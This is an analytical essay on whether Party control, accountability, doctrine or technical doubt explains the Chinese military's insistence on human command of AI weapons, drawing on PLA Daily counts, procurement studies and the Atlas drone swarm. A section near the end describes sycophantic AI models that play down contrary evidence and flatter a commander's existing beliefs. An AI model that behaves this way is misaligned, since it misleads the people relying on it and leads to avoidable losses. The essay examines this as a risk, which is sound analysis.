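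The uncertain cases are conventional attacks that a machine could carry out without human approval, especially when it is out of radio contact. Some officers describe weapons that find and attack targets autonomously. Yuan's exception would require a person to decide on politically sensitive attacks, and China's diplomats have taken positions that allow either approach. Any reluctance peculiar to the PLA would have to appear in these cases, as a refusal to delegate attacks that other armies would delegate.

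Even a promise of human control would not specify which human has control. The writers in Iida's study refer to "humans" and "commanders", and he mentions none who gives the political commissar or the Party committee a part in supervising the machine. A captain who may overrule a weapon satisfies every Chinese text that calls for human control, but the Party-control argument depends on his being there on the Party's behalf.

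## Political control, professional caution or technical doubt

A PLA captain might keep the power to overrule a weapon because the Party wants someone it appointed to be in charge, or because nobody yet trusts the software. His powers would look the same either way, but only the first reason would support the argument that Party control makes the PLA reluctant to delegate. So it matters why Chinese writers want a human in command.

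### What PLA Daily prints

In August 2026, Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, published the largest count of their reasons. It covers more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily printed between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 of them deal with AI, command or Party control. Within this subset, 45 articles from 2018 explicitly left the last word in operations that use AI to a human commander, compared with 153 from 2025.

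That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the newspaper's AI coverage also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share asserting the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Articles linking AI with command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase. As Lim points out, enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message that commanders remain in charge, though that message is not much more prominent than before.

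Lim searched the full texts for Chinese keywords and for phrases that appeared near one another. Lim counted an article if it explicitly left the decision or the responsibility to a human, with phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim treats the figures as a measure of how often the newspaper uses a certain framing rather than as an interpretation of each article.

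This method could wrongly count the 2020 article that looked forward to "data in the loop" rather than "humans in the loop" as a defence of human command, and it could miss a real defence that used unusual wording. It also gives an article that mentions the commander's authority in one sentence the same weight as a whole essay on it.

These articles give mostly professional reasons. A 2025 article argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim found that operational framings, which refer to the commander, the battlefield or the chain of command, outnumbered Party-control framings by well over 20 to one. If that ratio held in 2025 and each of the 153 articles used only one framing, at most about seven defended human command as a matter of Party control.

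Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. In the PLA, professional responsibility and Party control are not separate, so operational language can serve a political purpose. But the purpose Lim suggests does little to support the Party-control argument. Writers who defend the commander's prerogatives may be protecting the professional officer corps from encroachment by algorithms or by political actors. That motive would be political, but it would be the officers' own, and it might include resisting political commissars.

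The articles also reveal little about what officers believe, because PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission and nothing appears in it without authorization. Lim therefore treats the articles as evidence of the position the military has publicly committed to.

### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations for the PLA's caution predict different things about which human has to stay in command and what would make the caution unnecessary:

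| Explanation | Which human has to stay | What would end the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Party control | Someone the Party appoints and supervises | Another reliable way for the Party to control the machine |
| Accountability | Someone who can answer for a mistake | A clear rule on who answers for what the machine does |
| The teaching that people decide wars | People in general, including those who design and plan | Nothing, though almost any weapon can satisfy it |
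| Technical doubt | Someone able to catch the machine's errors | Better performance and convincing tests |

Accountability is the hardest explanation to separate from Party control, because PLA officers are accountable to the Party. The two differ in when they require an officer's involvement. Suppose an armed drone sinks a fishing boat. To hold someone accountable, the navy needs to know who launched the drone, what he knew and which rules he followed, but he need not have approved the attack itself. Party control requires that someone can still call off the attack if Beijing's wishes change.

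The 2025 article's claim that only humans can bear responsibility therefore supports the Party-control argument less than it seems to. PLA Daily's writers often want the commander to make the final decision as well as take the blame. But a commander who sets the conditions for firing could claim to have made that decision in advance.

### People, weapons and the atom bomb

Some of the language about human command is much older than military AI. In *On Protracted War*, his 1938 lectures on fighting Japan, Mao argued that weapons are important in war but people decide the outcome. This was a useful lesson for an army with poor weapons. PLA writers still repeat the idea, and a 2018 article in Lim's collection called the human the "leading factor" in war however far AI advances.

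Someone who believes this will say that people remain decisive whatever the latest machine can do. Another article in the collection said that even the most advanced information systems cannot replace human judgement, a claim about computers in general. The teaching may therefore explain much of the wording of Chinese texts, but not which decisions the PLA would not delegate to a machine.

Mao's teaching that people matter more than weapons has not stopped China from acquiring powerful weapons. He called the atom bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, and China tested one in 1964. Autonomous weapons should be even easier to reconcile with the teaching, because people design them and choose where to send them. The teaching also doesn't fully control what writers can publish, since the CNA survey found a minority who would take people out of the loop.

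Mao's teaching about human will and judgement is political in origin because it belongs to the Party's ideology, but it differs from the Party-control argument, which is about supervision. The teaching applies even to a guerrilla with no commissar present. It would not by itself rule out a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the Party could still credit the creativity of the engineers who built it.

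### Doubts about the machines

The best evidence for technical doubt is still the 2024 study by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at other universities 12. Most of the other 11 had authors with no stated affiliation.

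The experts expected AI to transform war, but they did not trust the AI of their time. They thought it was suited only to specific tasks with clear boundaries and could not make value judgements or distinguish combatants from civilians. They worried that losing control of a system could escalate a crisis, and that commanders would distrust recommendations nobody could explain. Some also worried that commanders would rely on the software too much.

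Many of their complaints were about problems that do not depend on Party control. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war recently, so it has little combat data for training intelligent weapons, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. A drone trained on data from those exercises might recognize a tank in a training area but miss one under rubble. Engineers also cannot test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may encounter.

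Technical weakness can also be a reason to give machines more autonomy. The experts complained that jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator and that long-range communication under water is difficult or impossible. Some therefore wanted better networks, while others wanted more autonomy so that drones could operate without the link. If its communications are unreliable, a military may have to either delegate decisions to its drones or lose the use of them.

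Bresnick concludes that most of the Chinese experts who discussed AI's shortcomings doubted that militaries could yet use it responsibly and effectively, and that these doubts largely matched the US Defense Department's. This is a serious problem for the Party-control argument, because it suggests that they would want human control even if the Party had no role in the army.

But Bresnick did not try to weigh technical reasons against political ones. The study covers technology, standards and testing, and leaves out concerns about operational concepts and personnel that the same articles raised, so it could hardly have found that Party control was the main worry. Six of the seven pairs of search terms combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which probably brought in more articles about escalation than a broader search would have. Bresnick also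 warns that censorship and self-censorship may have skewed the sample. Experts who fear for their careers may find it safer to criticize sensors than to discuss how the Party commands the army.

Some of the technical doubts, including the claim that AI struggles with abstract concepts and reasoning, are now out of date. The articles predate nearly all public experience with large language models. In 2026 these models helped American troops identify likely targets in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Bresnick's assessment has also changed. In March 2026, as Lim recounts, Bresnick and two colleagues argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's military AI was further along than most observers assumed.

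But concern about data has grown. Lim counted nine PLA Daily articles from 2018 that linked AI to matters such as training data or data quality, 77 from 2025, and 71 from the first half of 2026. Some warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Better algorithms do not solve this problem, because an army still needs realistic training data for a war it has not fought.

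As AI has improved since 2018, PLA Daily's insistence on the commander's final authority has become slightly more common as a share of its AI coverage. If technical doubt were the only reason for this insistence, it should have become less common. Accountability explains the trend better, since even a machine that made no mistakes could not be held responsible for a war. But nobody needs to defend a commander's authority against software that is too poor to take over the commander's decisions, so writers may state the limit more often as the software improves, whatever their reason for wanting it.

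### The same caution without a ruling party

The US military has no commissars or Party committees, yet it also requires human judgement over the use of force. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, according to the department's announcement of the revision.

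This standard is looser than it sounds. It does not require an operator to control the weapon constantly, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Someone who helped revise the directive in 2023 wrote in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, since jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Some of Bresnick's Chinese experts recommended autonomy for the same reason.

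American officials justify human control much as PLA Daily's writers do. The US position is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Similarly, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "clear human responsibility", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website.

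The same American official said that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is stricter than the directive's standard. Officials may thus promise the public more human control than their rules require. PLA Daily's promises about human commanders could likewise be stricter than the PLA's unpublished rules, so its articles are hard to compare with a binding directive.

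American practice can also be more cautious than the technology requires. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, its operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive weapon to operate with full autonomy, although the Pentagon has not confirmed this directly. Chinese texts are least clear about fully autonomous offensive attacks, so hesitation over them would not by itself distinguish the PLA from the US military.

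The American policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what would happen if the new version curtailed human judgement. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. A Senate committee has approved a draft bill that would write the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

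None of this has stopped the Pentagon from pursuing autonomous weapons quickly. It plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A military can insist on human judgement and still hurry to acquire such weapons, so PLA Daily's insistence on the commander's final authority is poor evidence that the PLA will move slowly.

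The comparison shows that wanting a human in command is not in itself a sign of Party control. The two militaries could still have different motives. The PLA might keep a commander in charge for the Party's sake and the US military for legal reasons, and their statements would still be similar. To suggest Party control, the PLA's caution would have to be greater than the US military's or different in kind. For example, if a revised American directive allowed offensive autonomous weapons and the PLA refused to use equally reliable ones, that difference would need an explanation.

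### What remains for Party control to explain

Very little in the public Chinese texts meets this condition. The exception that Yuan and colleagues made for politically sensitive attacks might meet it if PLA commanders used that exception to keep humans in charge of decisions that American officers would leave to a machine. A rule that a commissar must agree before a crew switches on an autonomous weapon would be clearer evidence, because a commissar's job is to represent the Party. Neither Iida nor Lim reports such a rule.

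The texts barely mention the Party, which could mean that Party control has little to do with the caution or that it is too obvious to mention. Metcalf noticed a similar omission in his smaller set of sources. Lim discusses two possible explanations for a different omission, PLA Daily's failure to connect Xi's purges with bad military data. Writers may be unable to print the connection, or the institution may not have recognized it. Neither explanation works well for Party control in general, because the Party knows that it controls the army and the army's newspaper often celebrates this.

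Writers may find it harder to publish the fear behind the argument. An officer can safely write that the Party commands the gun, but it is riskier to write that the Party might lose control of its drones, because this implies that its control is fragile. Even so, this kind of fear can still be published. In 2015, PLA Daily blamed the Soviet collapse on a party that gave up its army, and a writer who wanted to warn about autonomous weapons could have used the same example.

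The possibility that writers take the Party for granted is harder to dismiss, because people tend to state a shared assumption only when someone challenges it. Every senior commander owes his post to the Party, so readers of PLA Daily already know that he exercises the Party's authority. An American officer writing about human judgement similarly doesn't need to add that commanders answer to an elected president.

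Some Chinese writers have challenged the principle of human command, at least by implication. Li Minghai forecast strategic decisions without human involvement, and others would give machines command of tactical engagements. If human command mattered mainly because it preserved Party control, critics of these proposals would have had good reason to say so. Writers who say that no algorithm may replace the commander could also have named the Party committee, which formally makes a PLA unit's major decisions. Their choice of "commander" suggests that Party control was not their main concern, but they may mention only the commander because they are writing about combat, where he carries out the committee's decisions.

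The weight of this silence depends on how often articles would mention the Party under each explanation. Suppose a quarter of them would mention it if Party control were the main reason for keeping a human in command, and one in 25 would if it were not. Each article that leaves it out multiplies the odds of the Party explanation by 0.75/0.96, or about 0.78, so ten such articles would reduce the odds to about a twelfth of their starting value. But this calculation assumes that the writers chose their reasons independently, which is not true in an official newspaper. If they were all following one approved formula, ten articles might be little better evidence than one. And if they took the Party for granted, they would rarely mention it under either explanation, so their silence would be almost no evidence.

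Texts for a different audience, such as commissars' training materials or a Party committee's instructions for an unmanned unit, could help because they would be more likely to discuss what happens to political supervision when a weapon acts alone. If accountability and reliability were again the only reasons given for human command, it would be much harder to argue that Party control was the unstated reason.

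Several reasons can also apply at once. While the software is unreliable and nobody has settled who is responsible for its mistakes, the PLA has enough reason to keep a captain in charge, and a fear of losing Party control may not affect the decision. If engineers later built a system that made fewer errors than captains do, and a regulation assigned responsibility to whoever switched it on, a military that had been cautious only for technical and legal reasons would let the system fire. If the PLA still refused, Party control would become a much more plausible explanation than it is now.

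## Distrust of officers as a reason to automate

The Party's desire for control could also push it towards autonomous systems, as Kania noted in 2017, because leaders who distrust their officers may replace them with machines. Xi's purges have since strengthened this substitution argument. It is the most serious objection to the Party-control argument because it starts from the same premise, that the Party insists on control of the army and fears losing it, but leads to the opposite conclusion.

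### Software for a weak officer corps

The most prominent recent version of this argument is *China's AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University. It draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests, which they also used in a longer study, *China's Military AI Wish List*. They write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and worry that a fast-changing conflict will overwhelm it. In their view, decision-support systems could help these leaders anticipate an enemy's movements and make up for the PLA's lack of battlefield experience, so the PLA may be tempted to use them as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

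Procurement requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of why. An order for planning software could come from a general who suspects his colonels of disloyalty, or from one who thinks they have too much data to read. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul state the leaders' distrust as a fact, without quoting a leader or document to show it. They are more careful about its consequences, saying only that the PLA "may" use AI in this way.

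Their claim also concerns decision-support software, which the PLA could use to replace much of its officers' judgement without letting any weapon fire by itself. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul consider even that dangerous, because commanders who rely too much on computer-generated analysis may misread an enemy's military or diplomatic signals.

The case for automating also depends on whether a leader thinks his officers are incompetent or disloyal. The phrase "weak, inexperienced officer corps" is about competence. Decision-support software might help an inexperienced but loyal colonel a great deal, but a disloyal one could use it to work against Beijing more efficiently. Doubts about loyalty are therefore a stronger reason to take the decision away from officers altogether.

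### A commission with two members

China's leaders have complained about their officers' competence for years, and the purges suggest that Xi also doubts their loyalty. In September 2026, a PLA Daily editorial described the expulsion of top generals as eliminating a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

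The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. Li Shangfu fell from power in October 2023, Miao Hua in November 2024 and He Weidong in October 2025, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Jaehwan Lim notes that they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience.

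The commission's only remaining members are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. In October the Party's central committee confirmed the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but the communiqué that PLA Daily published announced no new commission members. Zhang Shengmin was still the commission's vice-chairman in early December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026).

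Lim attributes both the purges and the PLA's turn to AI to Xi's desire to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. In August 2026, Lim noted that Xi could fill the commission's vacancies at a single meeting of the central committee, and inferred that he was willing to tolerate them because he had not done so. The central committee met in October and left them open. This supports Lim's inference, although Xi may only be waiting for the Party congress due in the second half of 2027. It is harder to show that Xi is counting on AI to fill the gap. He told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, six years before the current purges began, so he must have had other reasons for wanting it.

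The purges also weaken the Party-control argument, which rests on the assumption that the Party would feel safer with an officer it supervises beside the weapon. That officer is less reassuring when the Party has just expelled the man in charge of supervising officers, Miao Hua. He ran the Political Work Department, which manages the Party's control of the army. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, judged that the PLA's internal system for preventing corruption appears to be broken.

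### When a distrustful leader delegates

An example with invented numbers shows when distrust favours the machine. Suppose a leader has to decide whether someone or something on a warship may fire without asking Beijing. The speed gained is worth 10 to him. A mistake, such as shooting at the wrong ship, costs 40. Disobedience costs 200, because it means that a weapon is acting against the Party's wishes. A machine disobeys in this sense if somebody captures it or tampers with it. The leader delegates if 10 is greater than

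risk of error × 40 + risk of disobedience × 200.

| Who or what would decide | Cost of errors | Cost of disobedience | Total | The leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: 5% error, 5% disobedience | 2 | 10 | 12 | Withholds authority |
| Machine: 15% error, 0.5% tampering | 6 | 1 | 7 | Grants authority |
| Machine: 25% error, 0.5% tampering | 10 | 1 | 11 | Refuses, because it is unreliable |
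| Machine: 15% error, 3% capture or tampering | 6 | 6 | 12 | Refuses, for a political reason |

The leader gives authority to the machine, although it makes three times as many mistakes as the officer, because he cares much more about disobedience than about error. This is a simple case of the substitution argument. His distrust rules out the more accurate option without making the machine any better. If he thought the officer only 1 per cent likely to disobey, the officer would score 4 and the leader would choose him over the machine.

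Any military might refuse the machine with a 25 per cent error rate, so that refusal is not evidence about the Party. Only the last refusal supports the Party-control argument, because the leader rejects a machine as accurate as the one he accepted when he is less sure who would control it. That refusal fits the argument better if he fears his own officers and engineers than if he fears foreign hackers, since every government worries that hackers might seize its weapons.

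The Party might refuse to delegate decisions to software because somebody could turn it against the Party, or because it might reach a conclusion the Party forbids. Little public evidence distinguishes the two reasons, since in either case an outside observer would see a ship that needs permission to fire. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk among the obstacles to using AI in PLA command, alongside bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data, but "political risk" could refer to either reason.

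The decision is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated risk of tampering, which nobody can measure well. With a 15 per cent error rate, the leader delegates if he puts that risk at 1.9 per cent and refuses if he puts it at 2.1. He will accept a higher risk of tampering if the machine makes fewer errors. At a 3 per cent risk, he would delegate if the error rate fell below 10 per cent. A leader who accepted no risk of disobedience could not delegate to officers either, and the PLA already lets commanders act first and report afterwards in an emergency. This weakens an objection that a defender of the Party-control argument could raise, that the Party calls its leadership of the army "absolute" and would not give up any of it for speed.

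The same arithmetic can favour keeping the officer. Suppose he is loyal but inexperienced, with a 25 per cent risk of error and a 1 per cent risk of disobedience. He scores 12, so the leader withholds authority. If decision-support software cut his risk of error to 10 per cent, he would score 6 and the leader could trust him to fire. The purchases that Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul describe are as consistent with the PLA buying AI to delegate more to officers as with buying it to replace them.

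### The people behind the machine

A machine cannot be disloyal by itself, but a leader who replaces a captain with one has to trust the people who build it, set its rules and maintain it. A company writes the software, a procurement office accepts it, technicians install the updates, and staff officers decide where and when the weapon may fire.

Xi has had trouble with several of these groups. Wuthnow's *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* reports that many of the officers purged from 2023 onwards came from the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, or the Equipment Development Department, which buys the PLA's weapons. Investigators also pursued senior executives of state-owned arms companies, including Tan Ruisong, a former head of the corporation that makes the air force's jets. Li Shangfu, the first member of the 2022 commission to be removed, had run the Equipment Development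 Department for five years.

Corruption of this kind mostly makes weapons less reliable. An official who takes a bribe to approve a poor drone may wish the Party no harm. He has raised the risk of error, such as the drone mistaking a ferry for a destroyer, rather than the risk of disobedience. Wuthnow thinks that the PLA may have received substandard equipment but finds too little evidence to judge how badly its readiness has suffered. Nobody has corroborated American allegations that some missiles contained water instead of fuel.

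Defenders of the substitution argument can reply that automation at least leaves fewer people to watch. A fleet of 100 crewed boats needs 100 reliable captains, while a fleet of unmanned boats might need a few dozen reliable engineers. But the engineers' failures would affect every boat. If each captain independently has a 5 per cent chance of disobeying, about five will disobey, and the other 95 can deal with them. If all 100 boats instead run the same software, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that someone corrupts it, the average number of boats lost falls to 0.5, but the leader risks losing the whole fleet at once. A leader who worries about captains disobeying individually would choose the software, while one who worries about a conspiracy might prefer the captains, because a conspirator would have to win them over one at a time.

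Xi could keep the controls close to himself, but recent events suggest that this has its own risks. The general office of the Central Military Commission acts as the gatekeeper for Xi and the commission's other members. Wuthnow described Zhong Shaojun, a civilian aide whom Xi brought in to help run the office, as one of Xi's trusted agents, and named Fang Yongxiang as Zhong's reported successor. Both were among the 16 military figures whose expulsion the central committee confirmed in its October 2026 communiqué. If Beijing had centralized control of autonomous weapons, men in their position might have passed on the firing rules.

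The same difficulty would arise one level down. AI might let a single headquarters direct a whole theatre of war. An analyst quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense (2024) saw "a perfectly coherent argument" for such an "all-empowered" commander. A leader who fears his generals would have more to fear from that commander than from the hundreds of officers the software replaced.

The Party could respond as it has with officers, by making two people share authority. Suppose a change to a weapon's firing rules needed the approval of two officials in separate chains of command, each with a 3 per cent chance of betraying the Party. If they acted independently, the chance that both would betray it is 0.09 per cent, low enough for the leader in the illustration to delegate. But as with a commander and a commissar, sharing authority could cause delay in a crisis, when Beijing might need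 to change the rules within minutes and one of the two could not be found.

### False reports become data

Lim raises another objection to replacing officers with automated systems. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report only what the leadership wants to hear. Decision-support software that uses their reports will repeat their exaggerations and make them look precise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly warned in 2025 that military AI trained on politically filtered intelligence could make Beijing overconfident about a war over Taiwan.

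Suppose ten missile brigades have 20 launchers each. Every brigade reports that 18 of them work, but the true number is 12. Planning software that adds up the reports will count 180 working launchers when there are only 120. A plan that needs 150 will look safe but fail. If the brigades had made honest mistakes, some would have reported too many and others too few, and the errors would have partly cancelled out. Officers with the same reason to exaggerate all err in the same direction, so collecting more reports does not help.

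Lim limits this objection to systems that depend on human reporting, such as readiness assessments, supply figures or personnel records. Systems trained mainly on sensor data, including those for targeting or tracking submarines, are much less exposed to false reporting because inflated readiness reports are not among their main inputs.

This is a problem for the substitution argument as made in *Foreign Affairs*. The software that would compensate for weak officers at headquarters depends most on officers reporting honestly, while a weapon that picks out targets with its own sensors depends on this much less. If Beijing mainly distrusted its officers' reports, it would have more reason to automate individual firing decisions than campaign planning.

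China's leaders know that units fake their readiness. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". According to Lim, PLA Daily used the phrase "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Officers may be lying more, or the leadership may have decided to crack down on fabrication, so neither the regulations nor the newspaper's coverage shows that the purges made the problem worse. Lim infers the effect of the purges from officers' incentives, which is reasonable, but nobody outside the PLA can compare its reports with the true state of its units.

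If the purges do corrupt the data, they could make leaders either less or more willing to delegate. If bad data raised a machine's error rate from 15 to 25 per cent, a leader who realized this would refuse to give it authority. Party politics would have caused his refusal, but he would be worried about mistakes rather than about losing control of the army. A leader who still believed the rate was 15 per cent would grant the machine authority he should have refused. Wuthnow argues that Xi cannot be fully confident in what the PLA tells him about its readiness. The same doubt should extend to its reports on tests of new weapons, since false reports can also lead to too much trust in a sensor-guided drone.

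More automation could solve part of this problem. A launcher could monitor its own engine and send the results straight to Beijing, giving the brigade's officers fewer chances to falsify them. But a technician might disconnect the sensor or leave a faulty one in place, so somebody would still have to inspect the sensor. An enemy could also corrupt data that no Chinese officer had touched. Some of the systems the PLA has requested rely on public information, and Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul warn that a rival military could flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial suppliers of satellite images.

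### Software that agrees with its user

A leader who is tired of officers telling him what he wants to hear may have the same problem with software. PLA Daily's June 2026 warning attributed this "sycophancy" to how developers train models and to human feedback. If people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, training on those ratings can teach a model to agree with them.

Suppose a commander believes a beach is undefended and asks a model to assess the landing. A sycophantic model gives more weight to reports that support his belief and plays down a radar signal from the hills behind the beach. The commander becomes more confident without learning anything new. Liu reported a PLA Daily warning that models could trap users in "information cocoons" and confirm choices they had already made. The newspaper expected this to cause more tactical and strategic miscalculations, greater losses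 and more collateral damage.

Lim describes false reports corrupting the data that goes into the software, but a sycophantic model can give a misleading answer even when its data is accurate. An army could have both problems at once. A brigade might exaggerate how many launchers it has, and a model might then give the most optimistic interpretation of that number because the general using it clearly wanted to attack.

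Sycophancy is easier to test for in software than in officers. Engineers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the user's stated opinion, and measure how often the answer changes. But the test helps only if the PLA wants a model that will contradict senior officers. If developers also had to make military AI politically reliable, as Mayer expects, they might train it to avoid some unwelcome answers while trying to stop it from flattering commanders.

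The warning gives the PLA a reason to be careful about whose judgement it replaces with software. But it does not support the Party-control argument, because PLA Daily warned of bad decisions and avoidable losses, which any army would want to prevent.

### Other remedies for distrust

No public PLA statement endorses replacing officers with AI. Lim found almost no support for the idea in PLA Daily, which has insisted since the early years of the AI boom that commanders keep the final authority. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing the change on an institution that has publicly taken the opposite position, and sees this as a reason to doubt that the change will work. But PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so its position is officially his too. A leader planning to replace his officers with machines would also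 be unlikely to announce it in the newspaper they read.

Xi could also replace the officers he distrusts with others. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, considers four models that Xi might use to tighten his control and doubts that any of them would solve the problem. Saunders thinks Xi will most likely combine younger generals, who might be more honest and compliant, with a stronger system of political work and better monitoring. Consistent with that forecast, the PLA sent lecturers in November to explain the October meeting's decisions to its departments and units. They reached more than 101,000 people directly through 37 lectures and 41 discussion sessions, according to Lianhe Zaobao. This effort suggests that the leadership has not given up on its officers.

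Xi can pursue these remedies and automate at the same time. Software could monitor officers by recording every order, comparing a unit's reports with satellite images and alerting Beijing when a ship leaves its assigned area. Distrust of officers could therefore lead the PLA to buy a great deal of AI while still requiring an officer to approve every shot.

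## What the PLA is buying, fielding and rehearsing

In 2023 and 2024, the PLA asked companies for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, another to search payment records for signs of gambling, and a system to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had joined. Probasco and colleagues found these requests while researching *China's Military AI Wish List*, but could not tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or others. If they were soldiers, the Party was seeking to use machines to supervise its army, though without taking any decision away from an officer.

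Purchases and exercises are a useful check on what Chinese officers write, because an author risks nothing by promising that commanders will always decide. An army that fears unsupervised weapons should buy ones that cannot act without permission, along with the radio links and locks this requires, while one that distrusts its officers should buy systems that need fewer of them.

### Nine thousand requests

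Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work. The PLA published these requests openly between January 2023 and December 2024, partly to attract firms outside the traditional arms industry. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related notices in a larger set of procurement documents, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and grouped the requests by purpose, such as command, targeting or surveillance. They counted virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing as AI-related, as well as software that recognizes ships, so the total is evidence of broad interest in AI rather than of a large number of weapons.

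They declined to calculate what share of the requests concerned decision support, targeting or unmanned systems. Many requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so they thought such figures could mislead. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study and found no requests for major weapon systems. The purchases that matter most to the Party-control argument are therefore largely missing from their data.

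Contract awards are slightly better evidence of real equipment than requests are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, with 1,560 organizations among the winners. The *Wish List* does not match requests with awards or show which projects produced something the PLA adopted, so the ratio of awards to requests, about a third, is not a success rate.

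The study is most informative about targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the moment to use it, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. The PLA wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar data, follow ships by combining several sensors, and help missiles tell a target from background clutter. Probasco and colleagues describe hardly any requests for software to choose the weapon or order the attack, the stage at which an officer normally gives permission.

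This gap would be expected if the PLA keeps the decision to attack for its officers, but also if it orders its weapons' firing software secretly from established manufacturers and advertises only for the rest. The study quotes no clause that either requires a person to approve an attack or waives that approval. Other researchers cannot easily look for one, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not reference individual documents, citing their sensitivity.

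Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. In a later essay, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) adds that the PLA asked for technology to pilot unmanned combat vehicles and for drone swarms that can coordinate attacks. Such a swarm decides which drone goes where and when, though a person may still have to start the attack.

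### One operator and 96 drones

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed the Atlas drone system picking its own target in a test. According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), Atlas scouted a range with three similar-looking targets, identified which one was a command vehicle, and launched drones that locked on and hit it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". Two weeks earlier, a defence ministry spokesman had said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, as China Daily (2026) reported.

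If the broadcast is accurate, Atlas chose among the three targets, and its drones kept their distance from one another and adjusted to the wind. The footage shows an operator at work, but CCTV does not explain whether the operator approved the target, started the attack or only watched, and Zhang's "we" could fit any of these roles.

CCTV also reported that one operator can control up to 96 drones. That ratio does not rule out human approval, because how much the operator has to delegate to the swarm depends more on the number of targets than on the number of drones. One launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so two vehicles could launch all 96 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. If every drone had its own target and the operator needed ten seconds to check each one, the checks would take 16 minutes. The operator would have to give up approving each target or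 let drones circle while they waited. If eight drones attacked each target, the operator could check all 12 targets in two minutes.

Atlas's maker, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), also makes stronger claims. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes CETC engineers as saying that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "without human controls". If that is true, and the PLA uses the swarm this way, the last human decision comes before the signal fails, and neither the operator nor Beijing can call off the attack afterwards.

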